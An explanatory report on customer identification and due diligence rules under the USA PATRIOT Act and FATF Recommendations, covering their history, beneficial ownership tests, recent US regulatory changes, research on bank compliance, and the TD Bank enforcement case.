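# Know-your-customer and customer identification rules under the USA PATRIOT Act and the FATF Recommendations

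## How knowing the customer became a legal duty

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks and other financial firms to establish who their customers are, understand the business those customers do, and monitor their accounts for misuse. In the United States, the duty grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a 1970 law that requires financial firms to keep records and report to the Treasury. Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added an identity check at account opening, and a 2016 Treasury rule added checks on who owns corporate customers. The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that issues recommendations for combating money laundering and assesses how well countries follow them.

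Money laundering means making criminal proceeds look like lawful income. Suppose a drug dealer has $90,000 in cash. The dealer owns a car wash, pays the cash into its bank account over several months, and records it as sales. The car wash then lends the money to a second company, which buys the dealer an apartment. Each step leaves a record at a bank, so an investigator should be able to trace the money from the apartment back to the cash, provided the names on the accounts lead to real people. If the second company's account is in an invented name, or if nobody at the bank asked who owns the company, the investigator can trace the money no further than that account. Reports to the government have the same weakness, because the Treasury can receive a report that gives the correct amount of a large deposit but names a depositor who does not exist.

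### From records to identities

The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) originally required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 and keep records that might help in criminal or tax investigations. Banks had no general duty to verify the identity of everyone who opened an account.

The international standard went further. FATF's first forty Recommendations, issued in 1990, called on countries to forbid anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names, and to make banks identify their clients from reliable documents. FATF dates from 1989, with the United States as a founding member, according to the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency.

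A 1992 housing law gave the Treasury power to make firms report suspicious transactions, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Financial Institution Customer Identification Programs Mandated by the USA PATRIOT Act* (2004). A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that a US financial firm files when it suspects a crime. The firm sends it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), and may not tell the customer about it.

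The amount of cash alone triggers a cash report, but a suspicious activity report (SAR) requires judgment. Someone at the bank has to notice that a payment looks wrong, which requires some idea of what the customer normally does. A $40,000 wire transfer, for example, is routine for an importer but odd for a student. The duty to report suspicions therefore already depended on banks knowing a good deal about their customers, and in 1998 the federal bank regulators tried to make that knowledge compulsory.

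On December 7, 1998, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Office of Thrift Supervision published nearly identical "Know Your Customer" proposals. The proposals would have required each bank to determine its customers' identities, the sources of their funds, and their normal and expected transactions. Banks would also have had to monitor accounts for transactions that did not fit that pattern and report any that looked suspicious.

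The public strongly opposed the proposal. The FDIC received 254,394 comments, of which 105 were in favor, according to its notice withdrawing the proposal, *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999). The Federal Reserve (1999) counted over 17,000 comments, and the OCC over 16,000. Most came from private citizens who called the proposal an invasion of privacy. Many of them also doubted that it would stop launderers and expected banks to pass the cost on to customers.

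Banks and their trade groups also opposed the rule, without exception. They objected to the expense, the distraction from preparing their computers for the year 2000, and the risk of losing customers to financial firms the rule didn't cover. Like the citizens, they argued that the regulators had no authority to issue it. They also called it redundant because they already knew their customers. The regulators partly agreed, since the large majority of national banks already had such policies, according to the OCC's *"Know Your Customer" Requirements* (1999). Knowing the customer was by then ordinary banking practice, and the dispute was about whether the government could require it. On March 23, 1999, the agencies jointly announced the rule's withdrawal after receiving what they called an "unprecedented number of comments" (OCC, 1999).

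### What changed by 2001

President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, two and a half years after the withdrawal and six weeks after the attacks of September 11. The attacks were surely the main reason for the reversal, but the duty had also changed in ways that answered some of the objections of 1999.

This time Congress imposed the duty by statute, which settled the argument about regulators' authority. The statute applied to "financial institutions" as the BSA defines them, including brokers, insurers, casinos, pawnbrokers and travel agents, so banks had less reason to fear losing customers to firms outside the rules. Section 326 also required much less than the 1998 proposal. It covered identity when an account was opened, and left out the source of funds and the profile of expected transactions, the parts of the proposal that looked most like surveillance.

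The September 11 hijackers are an awkward justification for identity checks, because they opened their US bank accounts in their own names, as the Congressional Research Service noted from the 9/11 Commission's final report. The Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph* estimates that about $300,000 went into those accounts. Some bank employees entered a visa number or a date of birth in the space for a Social Security number, but nothing the hijackers did gave the banks cause to file a suspicious activity report. A stricter identity check might have caught the missing numbers, but it would mostly have confirmed that the men were who they said they were. The Commission's staff judged suspicious activity reporting less useful against terrorist financing than against money laundering, the crime for which Congress had built the system. Accurate names do give investigators a trail to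 follow afterwards.

Section 326 orders the Secretary of the Treasury to write regulations jointly with the federal regulators of banks, securities and futures. At a minimum, the regulations must make financial institutions do three things:

- verify the identity of anyone seeking to open an account, "to the extent reasonable and practicable";
- keep records of the information they used to do so;
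- check whether the person appears on any government list of known or suspected terrorists that the institution has received.

Earlier Bank Secrecy Act regulations required identity checks for particular transactions, such as buying a money order or sending a wire transfer of $3,000 or more. Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act introduced a requirement to check identity when a customer opens an account.

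The Treasury and the bank regulators published their proposal in July 2002. It drew about 500 comments, mostly from the industry, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003). Industry commenters largely accepted the principle but disputed the terms. Some wanted no fixed minimum, so that each bank could concentrate on the accounts it considered risky. Some smaller banks wanted the rule to specify which documents to accept, because they feared that examiners would second-guess their judgment. Of the few private individuals who wrote, some saw the demand for a Social Security number as an infringement of liberty, while others hoped the checks would reduce identity theft.

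The agencies kept a fixed minimum but dropped some of the requirements that banks had found most burdensome, including the duty to keep copies of identity documents. They issued the final rules on May 9, 2003 and gave firms until October 1 to comply. The rules required each firm to have a customer identification program (CIP), a set of written procedures for identifying anyone who opens an account and verifying their identity.

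The rules covered banks, credit unions, savings associations, brokers, mutual funds and futures firms. Pawnbrokers and travel agents also fell within the statute's definition, but they had no CIP rule when the Congressional Research Service surveyed the field in 2004. When the agencies issued the rules, the government had not yet circulated any terrorist list under Section 326, although banks already had to screen names against the Treasury's sanctions lists.

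### How FATF's Recommendations bind countries

US banks are legally required to follow the customer identification program (CIP) rules, but FATF's Recommendations are not law anywhere. FATF cannot fine a country for disregarding them, so it relies on publicity and on banks' reactions to that publicity.

FATF (2026) reported after its February meeting that more than 200 jurisdictions take part in its global network. Each undergoes mutual evaluations, in which assessors from other countries examine its laws, visit, and write a public report. The report gives one set of grades for how closely the country's laws match each of the 40 Recommendations, from compliant down to non-compliant, and another for how well the system works in practice on eleven outcomes, from high down to low. A country can do well on either set and poorly on the other.

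FATF may place countries with serious failings on one of two public lists. "Jurisdictions under increased monitoring", which bankers call the gray list, covers countries that are carrying out an agreed plan to fix their failings. The harsher list is a "call for action" to other countries. On October 30, 2026, FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the gray list and kept Iran, North Korea and Burma on the call-for-action list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for enhanced due diligence, which means stricter checks than usual, for Burma.

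When FATF lists a country, the effects reach it through banks. A bank in Burma that wants to make dollar payments needs a correspondent account, which is an account at a bank that can clear dollars. FinCEN advises US firms to apply enhanced due diligence to such accounts when the foreign bank's license comes from a country on the call-for-action list. That makes the account slower and more expensive to run, and the US bank may decide it is not worth keeping. Either outcome hurts the importers and families who depend on the Burmese bank. The FACT Coalition calls banks "unofficial market enforcers" of FATF's findings, which seems fair.

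The United States has itself persistently fallen short on company ownership. In its 2016 evaluation it received high or substantial grades on eight of the eleven outcomes, moderate on two and low on one, company ownership, according to the Justice Department. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) describes the regime as robust but with "serious gaps" in timely access to information about beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is the individual who ultimately owns or controls a company, and US companies did not usually have to disclose theirs. FATF rated the country non-compliant on Recommendation 24, which covers the subject, and placed it in enhanced follow-up, which requires closer reporting on progress.

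That rating did not improve until 2024, when FATF raised it to largely compliant (FATF, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). The legal news site JD Supra links the upgrade to the Treasury's 2016 rule requiring banks to ask corporate customers who owns them, and to the Corporate Transparency Act, under which companies had begun to report their owners directly to FinCEN.

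The government then reversed most of the second reform. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted domestic companies and US persons from reporting, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In August 2026, FinCEN ended the requirement for US companies by final rule, according to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

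FATF published a new evaluation of the United States on December 1, 2026. It was based on a visit in March, so the grades predate the August rule (FATF, 2026). *FATF US evaluation 2026*, a commentary on offshore finance (Pycraft, 2026), summarizes the results. The country did well overall, with high or substantial grades on nine of eleven outcomes and ratings of compliant or largely compliant on 30 of the 40 Recommendations. Its grade for company ownership was low again, and its rating on Recommendation 24 fell back to partially compliant. The assessors estimated that the narrowed reporting rule would cover 11,667 foreign companies a year, compared with 32 million companies under the original. FATF has returned the country to enhanced follow-up, which is separate from the gray list, and given it three years to complete a list of actions, including removing the exemption for US persons.

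The United States has twice received the lowest grade on company ownership, ten years apart, without being placed on either FATF list, partly because its grades in other areas were strong. Another reason is probably that listing does much of its damage by restricting access to dollar payments, which US banks provide. FATF's pressure helped produce a US reform but was not enough to preserve it.

### The four measures, and three terms that people confuse

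FATF's main text on customers, Recommendation 10, sets out four measures that together make up customer due diligence (CDD). US regulators adopted the identity check in 2003 and the rest in 2016, when the Treasury issued what bankers call the CDD Rule.

| Measure in Recommendation 10 | Matching US rule |
|---|---|
| Identify the customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent sources | The CIP rules of 2003, under Section 326 |
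| Identify the beneficial owner and take reasonable steps to verify who that is | The CDD Rule's requirement to identify the people behind a company or other legal entity that opens an account |
| Understand the purpose and intended nature of the relationship | The CDD Rule's requirement to understand the relationship well enough to form a risk profile of the customer |
| Keep the relationship and its transactions under review | The CDD Rule's requirement to monitor for suspicious transactions and, depending on risk, to update customer information |

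The last two rows resemble parts of the withdrawn 1998 proposal that people wrote to the FDIC about in 1999. A risk profile is a looser version of the proposal's "normal and expected transactions", and monitoring against it serves the same purpose. The source of a customer's funds is the only item from the proposal that never became a general question for every account holder.

KYC is the general name for the whole activity, CDD is the set of four measures in the table, and CIP is the US legal form of the first measure only. People in the industry often use the three terms interchangeably. In the laundering example, a bank that has checked the registration papers and tax number of the second company, the one that buys the apartment, may well have completed its CIP. CDD also requires the bank to ask who owns the company and what the account is for, and to keep checking whether the payments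 fit the answers. If they stop fitting and the bank suspects a crime, it files a SAR.

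## Identifying customers and the owners of companies

### A person opens an account

Under the US customer identification program (CIP) rule, a bank must obtain an individual customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. The address must be a home or business street address, although people without one can give a military post office box or the street address of a relative or other contact. For a US person, the number is a taxpayer identification number, usually a Social Security number. A foreign customer can give a passport number instead, or the number of a similar government document with a photograph. The current wording is on the government's eCFR website, under *Customer identification program requirements for banks*.

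The bank must also tell customers that it is asking for this information to verify their identity. A few lines on the application page are enough.

Dana could have typed in somebody else's details, so the bank has to verify them. It can ask for a document, such as an unexpired driver's license or passport. It can also compare the details with a credit bureau's records or a public database, or check references with another bank. Its procedures for checking without documents must cover customers who, like Dana, never appear in person.

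The procedures must let the bank form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The bank doesn't have to be certain, and the rule doesn't specify how many sources must agree. Each bank decides how much evidence it needs, based on the accounts it offers, how people open them, and its size, location and customers. An online bank and a two-branch bank in a farming town could both comply with quite different procedures.

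The bank needs the four items before it opens the account, but it can finish verifying them within "a reasonable time" afterwards. The rule gives no number of days. Dana may therefore have a working account before the bank has confirmed who Dana is. For customers it cannot verify, the bank must decide in advance:

- when to refuse to open an account;
- what the customer may do with an account while checks continue;
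- when to close the account after those checks fail;
- when to file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

The bank must also check, within a reasonable time, whether Dana is on any federal list of known or suspected terrorists that the Treasury has designated for this purpose.

If a bank's customer already has an account with a brokerage, the bank may rely on the brokerage's identity check instead of repeating it. The reliance must be reasonable, and a federal regulator must supervise the brokerage. The brokerage must also agree by contract to certify every year that it has an anti-money-laundering program and will carry out the bank's checks.

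The bank must keep Dana's four items until five years after the account closes. It must keep its notes on how it verified them, including a description of any document it relied on, for only five years after making them. If Dana keeps the account for twenty years, the bank will hold the four items for twenty-five years but may discard the notes after five. If it does, an investigator in year ten could learn who the bank thought Dana was, but not how the bank had verified it.

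These requirements apply only to accounts, meaning formal and continuing relationships such as deposits, loans and safe deposit boxes. Cashing a check or buying a money order does not create an account. The rule also does not cover accounts that a bank acquires in a merger, because the U.S. Treasury reasoned that those customers did not ask the new bank to open an account.

### Taxpayer numbers and stablecoins

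Under the 2003 rule, a bank generally had to get the taxpayer number from the customer, except for credit card accounts, where the issuer could get it from a credit bureau. In June 2025, the OCC, the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) extended that exception to every type of account at the banks and credit unions they supervise (OCC, FDIC and NCUA, 2025). The Federal Reserve followed on July 31, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Morrison Foerster's *No Full TIN, No Problem* explains that a bank can now ask Dana for the last four digits and get all nine from a third party. The bank still needs the full number before it opens the account, and it can still ask Dana for it.

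The regulators argued that data breaches had made people reluctant to type a full Social Security number into a website, and that they had seen no extra laundering risk in two decades of the credit card exception where banks managed it properly. Opponents expected higher costs for banks that did not already pay for outside verification services. Some also doubted the data, and one bank trade association warned that the vendors' services were not really meant for preventing fraud or verifying customers.

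Banks' reports to FinCEN indicated that people committing check fraud and other frauds often opened their accounts online with false or stolen identification. The regulators acknowledged that this could be a reason to collect more information from online customers. They went ahead, however, because FinCEN found no indication in its analysis that the risk of fraud depended on whether the number came from the customer or from a third party. This is plausible, because Social Security numbers leak so often that knowing one is weak evidence of identity.

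A year later, FinCEN and the bank regulators proposed extending CIPs to companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually against the dollar. At present these issuers count as money transmitters, which must verify identity for certain transactions but do not need a CIP. The GENIUS Act, the federal stablecoin law, requires permitted issuers to have a CIP. FinCEN's *Proposed Rule to Implement GENIUS Act Customer Identification Program Requirements* follows the bank rule closely, with the same four items for individuals and a date of formation for companies. The comment period ended on August 21, 2026.

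The proposed CIP would apply to accounts at the issuer. According to FinCEN (2026), many issuers deal directly with only a small number of large firms, such as digital asset exchanges, which then pass the coins on to the public. Someone who buys a coin from an exchange or receives one from a friend has no account at the issuer, so the issuer's CIP would not cover them. Similarly, a bank knows who withdrew cash but not who holds it now.

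### False and stolen identities

About 1.6 million of the reports that financial firms filed in 2021, or 42%, concerned some abuse of identity, according to an analysis FinCEN published in January 2024. These reports covered $212 billion in suspicious activity. Because the figures measure what firms suspected, they include some innocent customers and omit forgeries that nobody noticed.

AI has since made false documents easier to produce. In November 2024, FinCEN issued an alert on deepfakes, which are images, audio or video generated or altered with AI. It had seen an increase in suspicious activity reports about them since 2023, many of which described false identity documents used to try to get past a bank's checks. FinCEN did not estimate how often such attempts succeed. Image generators have improved considerably since then, so the alert probably understates the present problem.

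The choice of verification method matters most when people open accounts remotely, because the bank sees only a picture of the document. Comparing the customer's details with a credit bureau's records can expose an invented person, but it works badly against a thief who has a real person's details, because those details will match. A document check should catch that thief if the photograph doesn't match, unless the document is a good forgery. Using both methods is safer than relying on either, although the CIP rule allows a bank to use only one.

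### A company opens an account

When a company applies for an account, the bank runs its CIP on the company itself. It collects the company's name, physical address and tax number, and may verify them with documents such as the articles of incorporation. These documents show that the company exists but often contain little about who owns it. The 2016 customer due diligence (CDD) rule, which banks have had to follow since May 2018, therefore also requires them to ask who the beneficial owners are.

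eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* sets out two tests. Under the ownership test, the company must name every individual who owns 25% or more of its equity, directly or through other companies. Under the control test, it must name one person with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. At most four people can each own 25%, so a company names between one and five people. It gives the bank the same four items for each of them that Dana had to give.

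The ownership test takes some arithmetic when companies own other companies. Suppose holding company A owns 60% of a firm and holding company B owns the other 40%. A has two equal owners and B has four.

| Individuals | Calculation | Share of the firm | Must the firm name them as owners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of A's two owners | 1/2 × 60% | 30% | Yes |
| Each of B's four owners | 1/4 × 40% | 10% | No |

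On the form, the firm names A's two owners and one person who controls the firm, who may be one of those owners. B owns 40% of the firm, but none of B's owners are listed because the ownership test applies to each individual's stake.

Stakes held through different companies add up. In an example from FinCEN (2026), Betty holds 20% of a firm through one company and 16⅔% through another. Neither stake reaches the threshold, but together they total 36⅔%, so the firm must name her.

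If a firm has five equal owners, each holds 20%, so none meets the ownership test. The firm then names only its controller, who could be a hired manager who owns nothing. The bank would have complied fully with the rule without learning any owner's name. It may set a lower threshold for customers it considers risky, but FinCEN accepts that a bank might reasonably decide that closer monitoring would be more useful.

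Many organizations are exempt from both tests, mostly because information about them is already available to regulators or the public. These include regulated banks, companies with publicly registered securities, registered investment funds and state-regulated insurers. Nonprofit corporations have to name only a controller. The rule also exempts some low-risk credit, such as store credit of up to $50,000 and equipment loans that the bank pays directly to the seller.

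The treatment of trusts is harder to defend. The rule does not cover most trusts that open accounts, except those created by a filing with a state office, according to the examiners' manual of the FFIEC, the council of federal bank regulators. If a trust owns 25% or more of a company, the company names the trustee. A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit, so the person who will get the money may not appear on the form.

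### Taking the customer's word

Suppose the firm in the table tells its bank that Omar is one of A's owners. The bank has to verify that Omar is a real person with the name, date of birth and identification number given. It may generally rely on the firm's statement that he owns 30% of the firm, without investigating the ownership structure, unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on that statement.

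The person who fills in the form need not be an owner and certifies only that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. Omar does not have to appear, and the bank can verify his identity from a photocopy of his driver's license, which the CIP rule would not allow if he were opening an account himself. FinCEN forbids companies to name a nominee (someone who stands in for the real owner) but makes the company responsible for complying. A criminal who persuades a cousin to sign as the owner can therefore pass every identity check, because the cousin's license is genuine.

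Law enforcement agencies advised FinCEN (2016) that even false ownership information is useful, because it helps prove unlawful intent and leads investigators to accomplices. For instance, they can question a cousin falsely named as the owner. This is a decent argument for requiring companies to name their owners, but it depends on someone having already opened an investigation. FinCEN estimated that the whole 2016 rule would cost between $148 million and $287 million a year, and said that it could not quantify the benefits.

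A bank could identify a company's owners more easily if somebody else had already established who they were. The obvious candidates are corporate service providers, which set up companies for clients and which FATF's standards call on to identify the people behind those companies. In a field experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether these firms do so.

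The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries. They varied the emails at random. In the baseline version, the customer came from a country with little corruption. In others, the customer worked in government procurement in a highly corrupt country or had a background that suggested a link to terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

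Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Mentioning the rules made no difference, but offering extra money reduced demands for certified documents. Providers were less likely to answer the apparent terrorist financier, but they treated the possibly corrupt official much like anyone else. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, contrary to what most people would have guessed.

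The researchers did not buy the companies, so some providers might have asked for documents later. The emails are also well over a decade old. Even so, given these results, a bank that receives a company's formation papers cannot assume that whoever prepared them knew who owned the company. If the provider never asked, the bank's form may be the first written record of the owner's name, which the customer supplies.

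### The registry that banks lost

From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small US companies to report their owners to a government registry and allowed banks to consult it with the customer's consent. A bank could then have noticed that a company had named Omar on its form and someone else in its report to the registry.

The registry would also have relied on information that companies supplied, so a dishonest company could have given it the same false information it gave its bank. But the company would have had to keep the two reports consistent, and a false report to the registry was a federal offense.

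In August 2026, FinCEN made its exemption for US companies permanent, so they no longer have to tell the government who owns them. Banks lost a database that they had hoped would help them meet their own duties (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). The exemption did not change the CDD rule, under which US companies must still tell their banks who owns them.

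### The changes of 2026

FinCEN has also reduced how often banks must ask. The 2016 rule required an ownership check each time a company opened an account, even if it had opened another that morning. Banks complained about this for years. In February 2026, FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) limited the duty to three occasions:

- when the company opens its first account with the bank;
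- when the bank learns of facts that cast reasonable doubt on what the company told it earlier;
- when the bank's own risk-based procedures for reviewing customers call for a check.

On the third occasion, the bank may reuse the old information if the customer confirms, even verbally, that it is still correct, and the bank keeps a record of the confirmation. Banks may still check at every new account if they prefer.

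FinCEN conceded that the repeated checks might have produced some useful information, but considered them inconsistent with a risk-based system. The loss is probably small, because since 2018 a company opening another account had been able to confirm its old answers instead of filling in a new form. But banks no longer have a routine occasion to ask. If Omar sells his stake to a stranger and the firm then opens a second account, the bank may not learn of the sale until something else prompts a review.

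On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed adding this relief to the CDD rule, along with two contentious changes. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes both changes. One would confirm that banks may ask about a beneficial owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors warrant it. The other would stop banks from accepting a beneficial owner's individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN) in place of a Social Security number. The tax authorities issue ITINs to people who have to file US tax returns but cannot get a Social Security number, many of them immigrants without legal status.

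Both changes carry out Executive Order 14406, in which President Trump linked illicit finance to unlawful immigration and to lending to people without work authorization. FinCEN argues that the changes protect banks from those risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the proposal "gives institutions more flexibility to effectively combat risk", according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). FDIC chairman Travis Hill also welcomed it, saying that banks could concentrate on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026). Three bank regulators had already warned in July that loans to people without work authorization might carry a higher credit risk.

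The credit argument makes some sense for a lender, since a borrower who loses a job or has to leave the country may not repay. It is much less relevant to an ownership check, which is meant to identify a company's real owner, because immigration status does not help a bank tell that person from a nominee.

The ban on ITINs has a similar problem. Applicants for an ITIN have to show the tax authorities proof of identity, so the number connects a company to a particular person. The proposal would also leave the CIP rule unchanged. An immigrant could still use an ITIN to open a personal account, but the same bank would have to refuse the number as identification for the owner of that immigrant's company. It is hard to see why a number that is good enough to identify a customer would fail to identify an owner. Some owners might respond by putting a relative with a Social Security number on the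 form, which would make the bank's records less accurate.

WilmerHale warns that Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine why a bank asked about someone's immigration status and whether the answer went to immigration enforcement.

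## Deciding how much checking each customer needs

A bank must identify Dana and the owners of Omar's firm even if it has no reason to worry about them. Under the risk-based approach, how much more it must find out, and how closely it must watch their accounts afterwards, depends on the risk they pose. A bank with a million customers cannot investigate all of them, and spreading its effort evenly would waste most of it on low-risk customers like Dana.

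### From a country's risks to one customer's

Under FATF's *Recommendation 1*, as published by its Caribbean affiliate, CFATF, each country must assess its own risks of money laundering and terrorist financing and share the results with firms. If a government finds that criminals mostly launder money through gold dealers, it can order banks to check gold dealers more strictly or make sure that banks include the finding in their own risk assessments.

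Each bank then assesses the risks posed by its customers, the countries it deals with, its products, and how it delivers them. It must document the assessment and keep it up to date, and its senior managers must approve the procedures for dealing with those risks. A village savings bank should have very different procedures from a private bank for wealthy foreign clients.

The bank can then judge the individual customer. The interpretive note in CFATF's *Recommendation 10* gives examples of what to look for.

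| | Suggests higher risk | Suggests lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Cash-heavy business; non-resident; nominee shareholders; ownership too complicated for the business | Regulated bank; listed company; government body |
| Country | Sanctions; serious corruption; support for terrorism | Effective controls; little corruption |
| Product or channel | Private banking; anonymous transactions; payments from unknown third parties | Life insurance costing under $1,000 a year; workplace pension paid out of wages |

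The bank should consider these factors together, along with the purpose of the account, the amounts involved and how long the relationship has lasted, before choosing a level of checking. Standard due diligence consists of the four measures in Recommendation 10. Simplified due diligence requires less work on these measures, and enhanced due diligence requires more.

| | Simplified | Standard | Enhanced |
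|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying identity | Can wait until after opening, for instance until transactions pass a set amount | Normally before or during opening | As standard, but the first payment may have to come from the customer's account at another well-regulated bank |
| Purpose of the account | Inferred from the type of account | Understood, with questions where appropriate | More questions, including the reasons for particular transactions |
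| Source of the money | No routine question | Checked where necessary | Source of funds or of the customer's wealth |
| Updating and monitoring | Less often, or only above a reasonable threshold | Enough to keep records current and see whether transactions fit | More often, with closer study of selected patterns |

Enhanced checks may include approval by a senior manager. A bank can apply different levels of checking to the same customer, such as standard checks when the customer opens an account and enhanced monitoring later. It cannot use simplified checks on a customer it suspects of money laundering.

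Until 2025, the FATF Recommendations told countries to require stricter checks where risk was higher, but let them choose whether to allow lighter checks where it was lower. A bank was therefore safe if it checked every customer more than necessary.

### Two accounts

The 2016 US rule applies the same idea through a customer risk profile, which FinCEN defines as the information gathered at account opening that serves as a baseline for judging later activity. The profile can be as simple as the customer and account type, and the bank does not have to give the customer a risk rating. The bank must then monitor transactions for anything suspicious, either by building the profile into its automated system or by consulting it after the system flags a payment.

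Suppose Dana works at a hospital and receives a salary of $4,200 a month in a personal checking account. The bank can infer most of what it needs to know from the type of account and the salary deposits, so it has little reason to ask where the money comes from.

Omar's firm, for example, imports kitchenware and sells it to market traders who pay in cash. The bank has reason to ask who the firm's suppliers and main customers are and how much cash it takes, and perhaps to request accounts or tax returns to support the answers. The firm expects to deposit $80,000 in cash a month and to wire $60,000 to two factories abroad, and the bank records those figures in the firm's profile.

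Seven months later the firm deposits $200,000 in cash, and most of it leaves within a day for a company that isn't one of the factories. The bank's system flags the payments and an analyst compares them with the profile. If the firm can show invoices for a large hotel order and a new supplier, the analyst closes the alert and updates the profile. If it can't, the bank probably files a suspicious activity report (SAR). FATF's note allows the bank to skip the questions and file the report if it reasonably believes that asking for the invoices would tip off a launderer.

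A problem would show up much sooner in Dana's account than in the importer's. Three cash deposits of $9,000 in one week look odd beside a hospital salary and suggest an attempt to stay under the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. The same $27,000 would not stand out among the importer's ordinary takings, which is why launderers like cash businesses. A dishonest importer could also tell the bank at the start to expect $200,000 a month. The laundered money would then match the baseline, unless the bank had checked the estimate against something other than the customer's word.

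FinCEN requires a bank to update a customer's profile when its normal monitoring turns up something relevant to the customer's risk, such as an unexplained jump in transaction volume or signs of a new owner. The US rule sets no fixed schedule for updates. This saves a lot of pointless paperwork, but a bank that monitors badly will also fail to update profiles.

### Whether banks respond to risk

The researchers behind *Global Shell Games* later tested banks directly. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, describe how they set up real companies and asked banks around the world for corporate accounts. They sent more than 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks on behalf of a dozen companies, according to the abstract in Findley, Nielson and Sharman, *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*

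*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an earlier draft, explains the design. The low-risk companies came from Australia and New Zealand. The high-risk approaches came from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh to suggest corruption, Pakistan to suggest terrorist financing, and the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles to suggest tax evasion. Some emails added that the owner would not disclose his identity because secrecy was of the utmost importance. The researchers also varied the stated size of the company's business from $500,000 to $30 million to see whether banks would take more trouble, or more risks, for a richer client.

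Banks barely distinguished between them. According to the abstract, banks were "moderately responsive to risk", but the effects were small and the amount of money made no difference that the study could detect. The researchers gave the same scenarios to 116 scholars of international political economy, who had predicted much larger differences. In the draft's results, banks refused the Pakistani approaches and the demands for secrecy more often, but those that stayed in the conversation were no more likely to ask who the owner was. Banks seemed to choose between accepting and rejecting a customer, whereas under the risk-based approach they should adjust how closely they check.

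The researchers suggest that large organizations follow scripts. A bank writes one procedure for opening company accounts to keep its staff from improvising, and the staff follow it. I find this explanation persuasive within its limits, but the experiment is a weaker test of the risk-based approach than it first appears.

The experiment's main measure of compliance was whether a bank asked for proof of the owner's identity, which banks must request from every corporate customer. A bank that correctly asked every time would therefore show no response to risk. The measure left out the extra checks that should vary with risk, such as questions about the source of funds. Only 22.7% of the emails got a reply. Some of the silent banks may have been screening out customers by ignoring them, although about 75% had also ignored a harmless test inquiry. The experiment also ended before the stage at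 which banks monitor payments.

### TD Bank

The most expensive recent failure happened at that later stage. Like every US bank, TD Bank was required to have a customer identification program (CIP). In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to file inaccurate cash reports and to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program. According to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between 2018 and 2024. Senior executives had put a "flat cost paradigm" ahead of updating the anti-money-laundering program to address known risks. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank.

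A customer's name and Social Security number are of little use if nobody checks whether the payments fit the customer. Staff can also undermine the checks. At one bank, tellers took gift cards as bribes for filing false or misleading reports while the bank handled over $400 million for people selling fentanyl and other drugs, according to the U.S. Treasury (2024). Another employee took bribes to open accounts for shell companies, which corrupts the identity check as well.

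FinCEN found that the bank had willfully failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion, less than a hundredth of one percent of the $18.3 trillion. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate investigations. But the $18.3 trillion is money nobody looked at, and almost all of it was presumably wages, rent and other ordinary payments.

TD Bank agreed to pay about $1.8 billion to the Justice Department and $1.3 billion to FinCEN, with some credit for penalties it owed other regulators. It admitted the facts in its plea agreement with the Justice Department but neither admitted nor denied the remaining allegations (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The OCC (2024) also restricted the bank's growth, which may worry shareholders more than a fine.

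### What the checks cost and what they catch

A 2020 GAO report examined what eleven banks spent on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act. Compliance cost about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. The sample was not representative, but the pattern makes sense because a small bank also needs a compliance officer and software but has fewer customers to spread the cost over.

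The benefits are much harder to measure, so for the 2016 rule FinCEN calculated how large they would need to be to justify its highest cost estimate. Using the Treasury's estimate that financial crime in the United States generates $300 billion a year, it concluded that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced illicit activity by 0.6%. The Treasury believed the rule would do better than that, but FinCEN offered no measurement showing that it would achieve even a 0.6% reduction.

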